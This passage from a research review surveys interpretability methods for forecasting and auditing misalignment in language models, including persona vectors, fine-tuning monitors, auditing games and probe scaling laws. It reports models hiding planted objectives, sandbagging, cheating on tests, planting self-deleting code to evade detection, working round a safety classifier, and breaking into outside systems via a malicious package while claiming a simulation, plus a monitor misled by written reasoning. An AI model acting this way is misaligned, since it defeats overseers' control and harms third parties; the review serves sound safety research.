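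The simpler score did well on a real dataset of conversations, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training it on only the 5% of examples that the simpler score ranked safest raised its evil score to just 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well.

These experiments test whether the scores rank examples correctly, not whether they predict how strongly a trait will appear. All four methods in the main comparison use activations or gradients, so the comparison doesn't show whether a language model could find the bad examples just by reading them. It probably could for blatantly bad medical advice, so the internal score is more useful when the text looks harmless.

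### A persona that appears before the behaviour

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and kept the 1,000 features whose average strength rose most. Finally, they amplified each of these in the original model to see which caused misaligned answers.

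Ten features had the strongest effect. The most powerful, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Amplifying these features made GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing them made the misaligned models behave better.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, its first and longest stage of training. Bad medical advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so a model later trained on such advice can easily fit it by strengthening that character. The character also affects the model's answers on every other topic.

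To see how early the toxic persona feature responds, the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. At 5% bad data, the feature was already substantially stronger for both code and health advice, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

This is the best-known evidence that an internal signal can change before behaviour does. But "before" here means at a lower share of bad data, not earlier in time. The model trained on 5% bad data had finished its training and passed the test, and it may never have misbehaved. A developer watching the feature would have learned that more data of this kind would be dangerous. The researchers had also selected the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, so they knew which feature to watch.

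A more impressive result is that the toxic persona feature was also stronger in a model that OpenAI had trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature had therefore responded to a problem that OpenAI had not selected it to detect.

Emergent misalignment also occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona", so reading that text would have been enough to raise suspicion.

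### Alarms during fine-tuning

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did measure timing. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every ten steps. At checkpoint $k$ they computed the movement along each trait direction $d_t$,

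$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\right) \cdot d_t$$

where $\bar{h}^{(k)}$ is the average activation over 115 neutral prompts. A regression model, fitted on four datasets, converted the seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if the real rate was above 6%. On three new datasets, 217 of 468 checkpoints were dangerous:

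| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | False alarms (of 251) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 4 | 5 | 0.989 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 8 | 64 | 0.939 |
| Size of the change in activations | 52 | 5 | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 102 | 40 | 0.763 |

The monitor that used all seven traits did much better than one that used a single persona vector, which raised a false alarm on a quarter of the safe checkpoints. However, nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous. If only one in a hundred were, about a third of the seven-trait monitor's alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

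As with the loop detectors, the high AUROC also does not mean that the alarms came early. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised its alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run a full behavioural test, not to provide advance warning. However, all five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, which is some evidence that the monitor can predict the behaviour.

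The monitor responded to the content of the training data, not just to how much the activations changed. The researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless answers sometimes changed the activations nearly three quarters as much as the dangerous advice did, but the monitor raised false alarms on only 0.9% of safe checkpoints.

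The monitor was less dependable when the training setup changed. The main runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When fine-tuning updated all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint without refitting, and 16% after refitting on that model's own runs. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

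### The same data can have different effects

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to forecast from the first step of training. For question $i$, let $M_i$ be the log probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. If $u$ is the change in the weights at the first step, the quantity

$$R_i = \nabla M_i \cdot u$$

estimates how much that step will push the model towards the misaligned answer. Nadaf computed it for 75 groups of questions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and compared it with what happened over the next 375 steps. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80.

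This forecast mostly predicts which questions are easy to shift by any training, so a developer could not have used it to decide which dataset to avoid. The preference for misaligned answers also rose on average when Nadaf trained the model on the harmless version of the insecure code, and a first training step on ordinary chat pushed the model towards misalignment more directly than a first step on insecure code did. A judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of freely written answers as misaligned after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the harmless version.

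Nadaf's interventions give better evidence that personas are involved. Removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have worked partly by preventing the model from learning from that data at all.

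The training method can matter as much as the data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while updating all the weights produced 0.3%. On one set of prompts, LoRA moved the activations towards the persona direction and full fine-tuning moved them away from it. On a second set, both methods moved them away, full fine-tuning further. A forecast based only on the data and the original model, such as the dataset's projection difference, is the same for both methods, so it cannot predict both results.

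Bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment under full fine-tuning, in about 19% of answers. Steering the model away from the persona direction during that training raised the rate to about 28%, when it should have lowered it. In the 7-billion-weight version, steering raised the rate from about 24% to 50%. Drake and Eberstadt think that the persona is a shortcut for learning some datasets and only one part of a more distributed solution for others. A measure of how much the persona helps the model to fit the data correctly ranked four datasets by how much misalignment they caused. That is encouraging but could easily be luck, since a random ordering would be right one time in 24.

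The fault may also involve more than the known persona directions. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared a misaligned Qwen2.5-7B with the original and found one feature that accounted for most of the misalignment. Its cosine with the persona directions was about 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees. That is far more overlap than two random directions would have, but someone tracking only the persona vector would miss most of the change.

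### Forecasts that ignore the activations

Some of the most accurate forecasts in this area use behaviour alone. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured how often the trait appeared in others. The two rates followed roughly a straight line after a standard transformation:

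$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take $\alpha = -0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$. If 84% of answers in the trained domain are unsafe, the transformed value is 1, the prediction is −0.2, and the expected rate in the other domain is 42%. If the rate in the trained domain is 50%, the expected rate is 21%.

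For each pair of domains, roughly the same line fitted models from different families. When the researchers used the line to make predictions for a model they had left out of the fit, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. The method requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it can forecast how far a trait will spread but not whether it will arise. A developer with test questions for the other domain could also measure the spread directly by asking the model those questions.

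Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, forecast a fault before the training run starts. They studied small Qwen3 models that learn to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are cheats. The simulator keeps, for every training problem, the probabilities $S_t$ that an attempt will be correct, a cheat or something else. At each step it samples a batch of attempts $B_t$ and updates the probabilities:

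$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The first term strengthens or weakens existing habits, and the second adds new ones. Deng and colleagues learned both terms from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then predicted the onset for eight unseen training plans on a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation across plans was 0.85. Running each plan five times and using the results to predict further runs gave a larger error, 23.5%, and a lower correlation, 0.67.

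The model's rate of cheating before training predicted the onset poorly, so the simulator had to learn how cheating spreads, but it didn't need activations. None of the internal methods described above has forecast the timing of a fault this well, although the comparison is loose because the faults and models differ. SimHack also needs a detector for each cheat, so it couldn't count cheating that was hard to recognise.

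### Sudden learning

Models sometimes acquire an ability abruptly. Researchers could anticipate this with a progress measure, an internal measure that rises smoothly before the ability appears. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does modular addition (adding as on a clock face), then showed that the mechanism had grown gradually while accuracy on new sums stayed poor. They had to understand the finished mechanism before they could track its growth.

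*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a similar case in language models. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In 34 transformers, they formed at about the same time as the models abruptly got better at using context, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. This timing supports the idea that induction heads explain the improvement, but they give no warning of it because they form at about the same time. Researchers also disagree about how many such jumps are real, because a strict measure such as exact accuracy can make steady progress look sudden.

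*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) found no clear early signal in larger models. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave checkpoints of the Pythia models a list of paired words, some distracting text, and a question about one pair. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, a probe's accuracy rose from 26% at the first checkpoint to 97% at the last, while the model's own accuracy reached 61%. At the last checkpoint, the probe found the right word on 95% of the questions the model got wrong.

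It is unclear whether the knowledge came before the behaviour. The estimated lag between the onsets of the two curves was a factor of only 1.15 in training steps, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.63, which includes no lag. The probe was also above chance at the first checkpoint, so its true onset is unknown. The curves differed clearly in how high they rose. In a separate test late in training, a classifier given only the logits of the possible answers did about as well on the model's errors as one given the final activations.

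Other directions form very early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pretraining, and these vectors still steered the finished chat model. However, the directions exist whether or not the finished model will misbehave, so finding one early shows only that the model can play a character. Later training on human preferences also made the "evil" and sycophantic directions less effective.

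Anyone tracking a signal through training also has to check that it still measures the same thing. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a probe on a base model, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 71% during reinforcement learning on code. Probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports much greater stability. Its three concept directions kept a cosine of at least 0.99 after reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat. The two results concern different models and different kinds of direction, so a developer would have to test stability in each case.

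### Naming the fault first

The main limit of these designs is that someone must usually identify the trait or mechanism before tracking it. A persona vector starts from a description of the trait, Nghiem's monitor needs labelled examples of dangerous training, and Nanda's measures came from a circuit that his team already understood. In tests by Nghiem and colleagues, leaving three harmful-advice datasets out of the fit raised the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor missed to only 7.6%, but also leaving out the extreme-sports data raised it to 68%, because most of the models then had few clear cases of misalignment to learn from.

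Wang and colleagues tried to loosen this requirement by ranking SAE features only by how much they changed on the training data, without prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million. A person could read a hundred descriptions and might well suspect these four. But the researchers already knew which features mattered and had not tested whether they could pick out the harmful ones without that knowledge, as investigators must in a blind audit.

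## Blind audits and pre-release checks

In a blind audit, investigators have to find out what is wrong with a model without being told what to look for. A company about to release a model is in much the same position, except that it doesn't know whether there is a fault to find. Researchers practise on model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted fault, so that they can score the investigators against a known answer.

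### An auditing game with four teams

In support of his "brain scan", Amodei cited a practice audit of this kind, which Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran as a game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective and to conceal it under questioning. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

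Amodei's account of the game doesn't show how much interpretability tools contributed to these successes. A team with several sources of evidence may not need all of them to find the fault, and four teams are too few to separate the effects. The same people also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

In another game in 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did badly on tests. Investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify them. So prompting is not always enough, but this result does not show that access to the activations would have been enough.

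### Fifty-six models with hidden faults

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit any number of times. They planted 14 faults in Llama-3.3-70B. Some, such as flattery, show up in many conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another gives only praise to researchers from Anthropic.

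The researchers planted each fault by training the model on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning on evasive answers or KTO, a method that also penalises confessions. Combining the faults with these methods produced 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another model judged any of them right. Each figure in the table comes from 896 audits, 16 of each target.

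| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the target's answer for it. User-turn sampling makes the target write what the user would say next, and text completion prompts the target without the chat format. None of these three methods needs access to activations. They made no difference when the agent used them unaided, but they helped a lot when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results together.

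Five of the tools used activations: two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models trained on documents and only lightly trained to conceal the fault, the five tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Steering towards honesty lowered that average, and the other four must have averaged about 51%. On models trained on demonstrations, with the same light concealment training, the five tools made almost no difference. On models trained with KTO, the agent's success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. The SAE and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target.

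The internal tools therefore helped most where audits were already easiest. That is discouraging, because a dangerous fault in a real model would probably not come from training on documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, so faults that emerge more diffusely in ordinary training may be harder to find than any they studied.

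### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted fault. Tools that passed often failed to improve the audits, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that an agent can have evidence of a fault without forming the right hypothesis about it. One model in the benchmark writes programs that cheat by hardcoding the expected answers to tests. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded answers. Agents can also misinterpret black-box evidence. Petri's reports accurately described a model that grows increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent misread this as sycophancy.

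Tools can also mislead the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to misalignment it did not have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads. The agent also questioned the target only about a third as often when it had Petri's reports.

The SAE's best result came from a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits of the version trained on documents. With the SAE, it did so in eight, after features for AI governance and for criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Here, internal evidence directed an investigator to an unknown fault. But the agent succeeded in 14 audits with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers had developed their tools, so this was not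 an independent test.

A stronger investigator might get more from the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But the scoring is generous. A release team that received ten guesses might have to check nine wrong ones. Every model in the benchmark also has a fault, so the results do not show how often an audit would report a fault in a model that has none.

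### What Anthropic's system cards add

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a detailed analysis of the model's internals. The researchers used SAE features and an activation verbalizer, a tool that summarises an activation in ordinary English. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before it released the model in agentic tools.

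The clearest finding that behavioural tests had missed was that the model was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so. The researchers took automated audits, removed those in which the scenario itself mentioned testing, and looked for signs that the model still represented its situation as a test. They found such awareness in 7.6% of turns, and in most of these neither the answer nor the written reasoning mentioned it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous.

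This matters for forecasting because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in use. One possible remedy is to steer the model away from its internal representation of being tested and run the test again. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites earlier work by Anthropic on a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering of this kind was more effective than complex methods.

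Other parts of the analysis explain incidents that people at Anthropic had already noticed. In one, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code that would run with extra privileges and then delete itself. The model wrote that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean, which is plausible. But features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as it wrote, and the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". This internal evidence counts against the innocent explanation.

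The tools do not always support the same judgement. In another case, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way round the block. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. The verbalizer's summary, however, described the workaround as a legitimate requirement of the task. Anthropic concludes that the features represented the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

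One experiment in the card comes closer to forecasting failures. The researchers collected sessions in which an earlier version had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and examined the activations just before it acted. Compared with similar sessions in which the model stopped to think, directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" were stronger on average, and directions for caution and rigour were weaker. Steering the model toward positive emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, so the signal both precedes the failure and helps cause it. But an operator cannot tell from a difference in averages how many destructive actions an alarm would catch, or how many harmless sessions it would interrupt.

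A high reading on some features that seem to warn of bad behavior could come before either a violation or a refusal. Amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to search for credentials, because it began to refuse the task. In other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely, while stronger amplification suppressed it.

The analysis was least successful at explaining the effects of training. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions became more common after pretraining, but Anthropic found it difficult to attribute these changes to particular representations, partly because the causal effect of a feature often changed during training. In some cases, the researchers found the source by searching the training data for key phrases, which requires no access to activations.

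### Break-ins that nobody predicted

In June 2026, Anthropic published a card for a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5. In behavioural tests, it was roughly as aligned as an existing model, Opus 4.8. The company wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these were transgressive.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company had discovered this by reviewing transcripts, and it found a fourth incident in August. In each case, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

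In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic examined whether the model had believed this. Much of the evidence was behavioural. The researchers showed each piece of output from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. It then wrote that the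 target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as often as without the added signs.

The assessment also used internal evidence, which Anthropic gathered after the events. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, produces a paragraph describing an activation. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model referred to a simulation, this tool produced descriptions implying that the environment was real. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool does so when the environment really is simulated. A second tool detected traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

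Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not reflect its internal state. That seems right, and some of the evidence is even weaker. In a related incident, an internal research model often stated that it would never attack a real target and then carried on. The autoencoder showed stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and in none of the answers where the model stopped. But in that experiment, the model stopped after only 15 of the answers that ruled out attacking real targets. If those 15 were the comparison, there would be about a 50% chance of finding no signs among them even if the underlying rate were the same.

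No internal check had predicted the break-ins. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution. When the researchers built a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for the two newest models. An ordinary behavioural test could therefore have revealed the tendency if someone had thought of the scenario. An internal method could, in principle, find such a tendency without the right scenario.

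Such a warning is easy to miss. Anthropic had earlier trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises in accepting failure and respecting boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers removing the exercises a mistake. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents rather than a finding from interpretability.

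### Forecasting from outputs alone

Some failures are missed in testing only because they are rare. A test may contain a thousand prompts, while a popular model answers billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk in deployment from a small test, without using activations.

Even a prompt that the model refuses nearly every time has some small probability of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for every prompt in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, so that $Q(1000)$ is roughly the highest probability to expect among 1,000 prompts. They found that the largest probabilities tend to follow

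$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. They fit this relation to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to larger $n$. In the following example, $-\ln Q$ halves whenever $n$ grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts $n$ | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 |

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts can measure the values in the first two rows and forecast the others. Even if each of 100,000 prompts has only a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

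To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely several Claude models were to write a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, only 72% of forecasts were that accurate, and the average error was a factor of about 50, which implies that the rest were off by a factor of thousands on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low and therefore understated the risk.

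The method did better in a more realistic experiment, where the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of information. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

They also applied the method to misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.14 on average in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the small test had made the model prefer that answer.

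None of the internal findings in Anthropic's cards has an error rate like these. But Jones and colleagues' method requires someone to name the behaviour first and to have prompts that resemble those in real use. They tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many prompts and did not study changes in the kind of prompt. The method would also have missed the PyPI incident, because Anthropic had no tests of that situation to extrapolate from.

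### How far a release decision can rely on interpretability

Amodei argues for relying on internal evidence because a deceptive model's behaviour is the wrong place to look for deception. He compares judging a model by its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is unreliable. He expects formal "brain scans" to become a key part of how companies test and deploy their most capable models, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. He opposes requiring these scans by law for now, because it is unclear what a law should require. Given AuditBench and the break-ins, Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 looks unachievable.

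In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a large model is a complex system like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking molecules. They say that reducing terabytes of weights to an explanation people can use, perhaps a paragraph long, has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also list methods that produced disappointing results. For example, DeepMind spent months identifying components of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but those components explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

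The point about unusual cases is serious for release decisions, and it is consistent with circuits leaving out a model's errors. But the critique concerns explanations based on neurons and circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as in work on persona vectors, which also requires looking inside the model. They describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent", which is hard to reconcile with the detection of unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview.

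*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from 2022, argues more generally that the behaviour of an advanced AI may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to predict it than to run the system in its actual environment. A reader replied that this rules out detailed predictions but not coarse ones. Nobody can predict the individual moves of AlphaZero, a chess program, without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether a model is still in training, change its result, and see whether the model starts to misbehave. Steering against test awareness is a modest version of this idea.

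Nanda no longer believes that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, as he explains in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He argues that people who distrust behavioural tests hold interpretability to a lower standard, even though superposition and the errors of current tools undermine it just as much. The hardest problem is proving that a model is not deceptive, because a search that finds no deception may have missed it. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that any current approach can provide this for an AI far more intelligent than people.

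He still wants interpretability used as one check among several, because it may catch what the others miss. How much a check adds depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the others'. Suppose tests of behaviour miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 50%. If the mistakes are independent, 10% escape both, but if the internal check catches only models that the tests also catch, 20% still escape. AuditBench shows little sign of independence so far, since black-box tools succeeded more often than the SAE even where the SAE did best.

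In the discussion below *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader proposed a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any hidden problems there might be in it. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the small parts they try to explain. A third thought a complete inventory was unnecessary, because developers mainly need to know whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. This is more achievable, but it requires a measure that stays valid across models, and the causal effects of features in Mythos Preview changed even within a single training run.

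Some readers also questioned Nanda's view that monitoring a model's written reasoning is a more promising place to start, because they expected future models to reason in forms that people cannot read. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it treated the model's written claims about a simulation as evidence that no harm was possible. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Probe classifiers for cyberattacks flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three main incidents, including many before the models reached the internet. But those earlier turns were part of the hacking exercise that the models had been told to do, so the flags would not have distinguished the assigned attack from the real one.

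## Probes in larger models

Most of the probes described so far were used on models with fewer than 100 billion weights. Probes usually work better on larger models, and researchers can roughly predict by how much, when the data resembles the probe's training data, but the improvement often disappears on other data.

### Two laws for probe error

Wu and Wei (2026) report the most thorough measurements in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The six tasks were to detect false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and harmful instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

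Wu and Wei built their own datasets because a probe could do well on the public ones from vocabulary alone. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. In the new datasets, the examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, one pair contains the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps.

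They define a probe's error as $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. Their main probe reads every layer at every token. With a million labels, its error falls as a power of the model's size,

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. For truth judgement in the Qwen2.5 family, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22, so doubling the size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. Halving it takes a model more than 20 times as large.

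The same form fits the other families, but with different slopes:

| Family | Sizes tested | Effect of doubling the size on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | × 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 | 4, from E2B to 31B | × 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | × 0.86 |
| OLMo-3 | 2, 7B and 32B | × 0.89 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | × 0.93 |

Some of these slopes are based on very little data. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, $\alpha$ ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and it became stable only when they used about four sizes spanning a factor of ten. Long-range forecasts depend heavily on the slope. If the fitted lines continued, reaching an AUROC of 0.99 would take more than 200 trillion weights on the Qwen2.5 line and about 600 billion on the Qwen3.5 line.

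A developer with fewer than a million labels needs the second law, which gives the error for $D$ labels:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The error starts at 0.5 and falls towards the floor $E(N)$, and the fraction is the share of that distance still to go. Because the formula multiplies $D$ by $\sqrt{N}$, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share. For truth judgement in Qwen2.5, $B$ is 3,400. A model with 32 billion weights has a floor of

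$$0.15 \times 32^{-0.22} \approx 0.07$$

and with 1,000 labels its predicted error is

$$0.07 + 0.43 \times \frac{3400}{3400 + 1000 \times 5.66} \approx 0.23$$

which is an AUROC of 0.77. With 10,000 labels the prediction improves to 0.09. A model with one billion weights would have an error of 0.42 with 1,000 labels, not much better than guessing.

The actual 32-billion-weight model needed about 4,700 labels to reach an error of 0.20, while the law implies about 1,400. A curve fitted to that model alone gives an error of roughly 0.32 at 1,000 labels. The law uses one value of $B$ for all seven Qwen2.5 models, and the models with 7 and 32 billion weights both learn more slowly than it predicts.

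*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (2026) gives a rougher estimate of the same trend. Across the 12 models it tested, which had 0.5 to 176 billion weights, AUROC rose by about 5% for every tenfold increase in size. On Wu and Wei's Qwen2.5 curve, AUROC rises by 7%, from about 0.85 at 1 billion weights to 0.91 at 10 billion.

Some things, however, do not become easier to read in a larger model. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests of paired words, a probe at a fixed middle layer was near chance on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights. Its accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.71 in all the models with a billion weights or more, with no clear gain as size increased further.

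### How well the laws extrapolate

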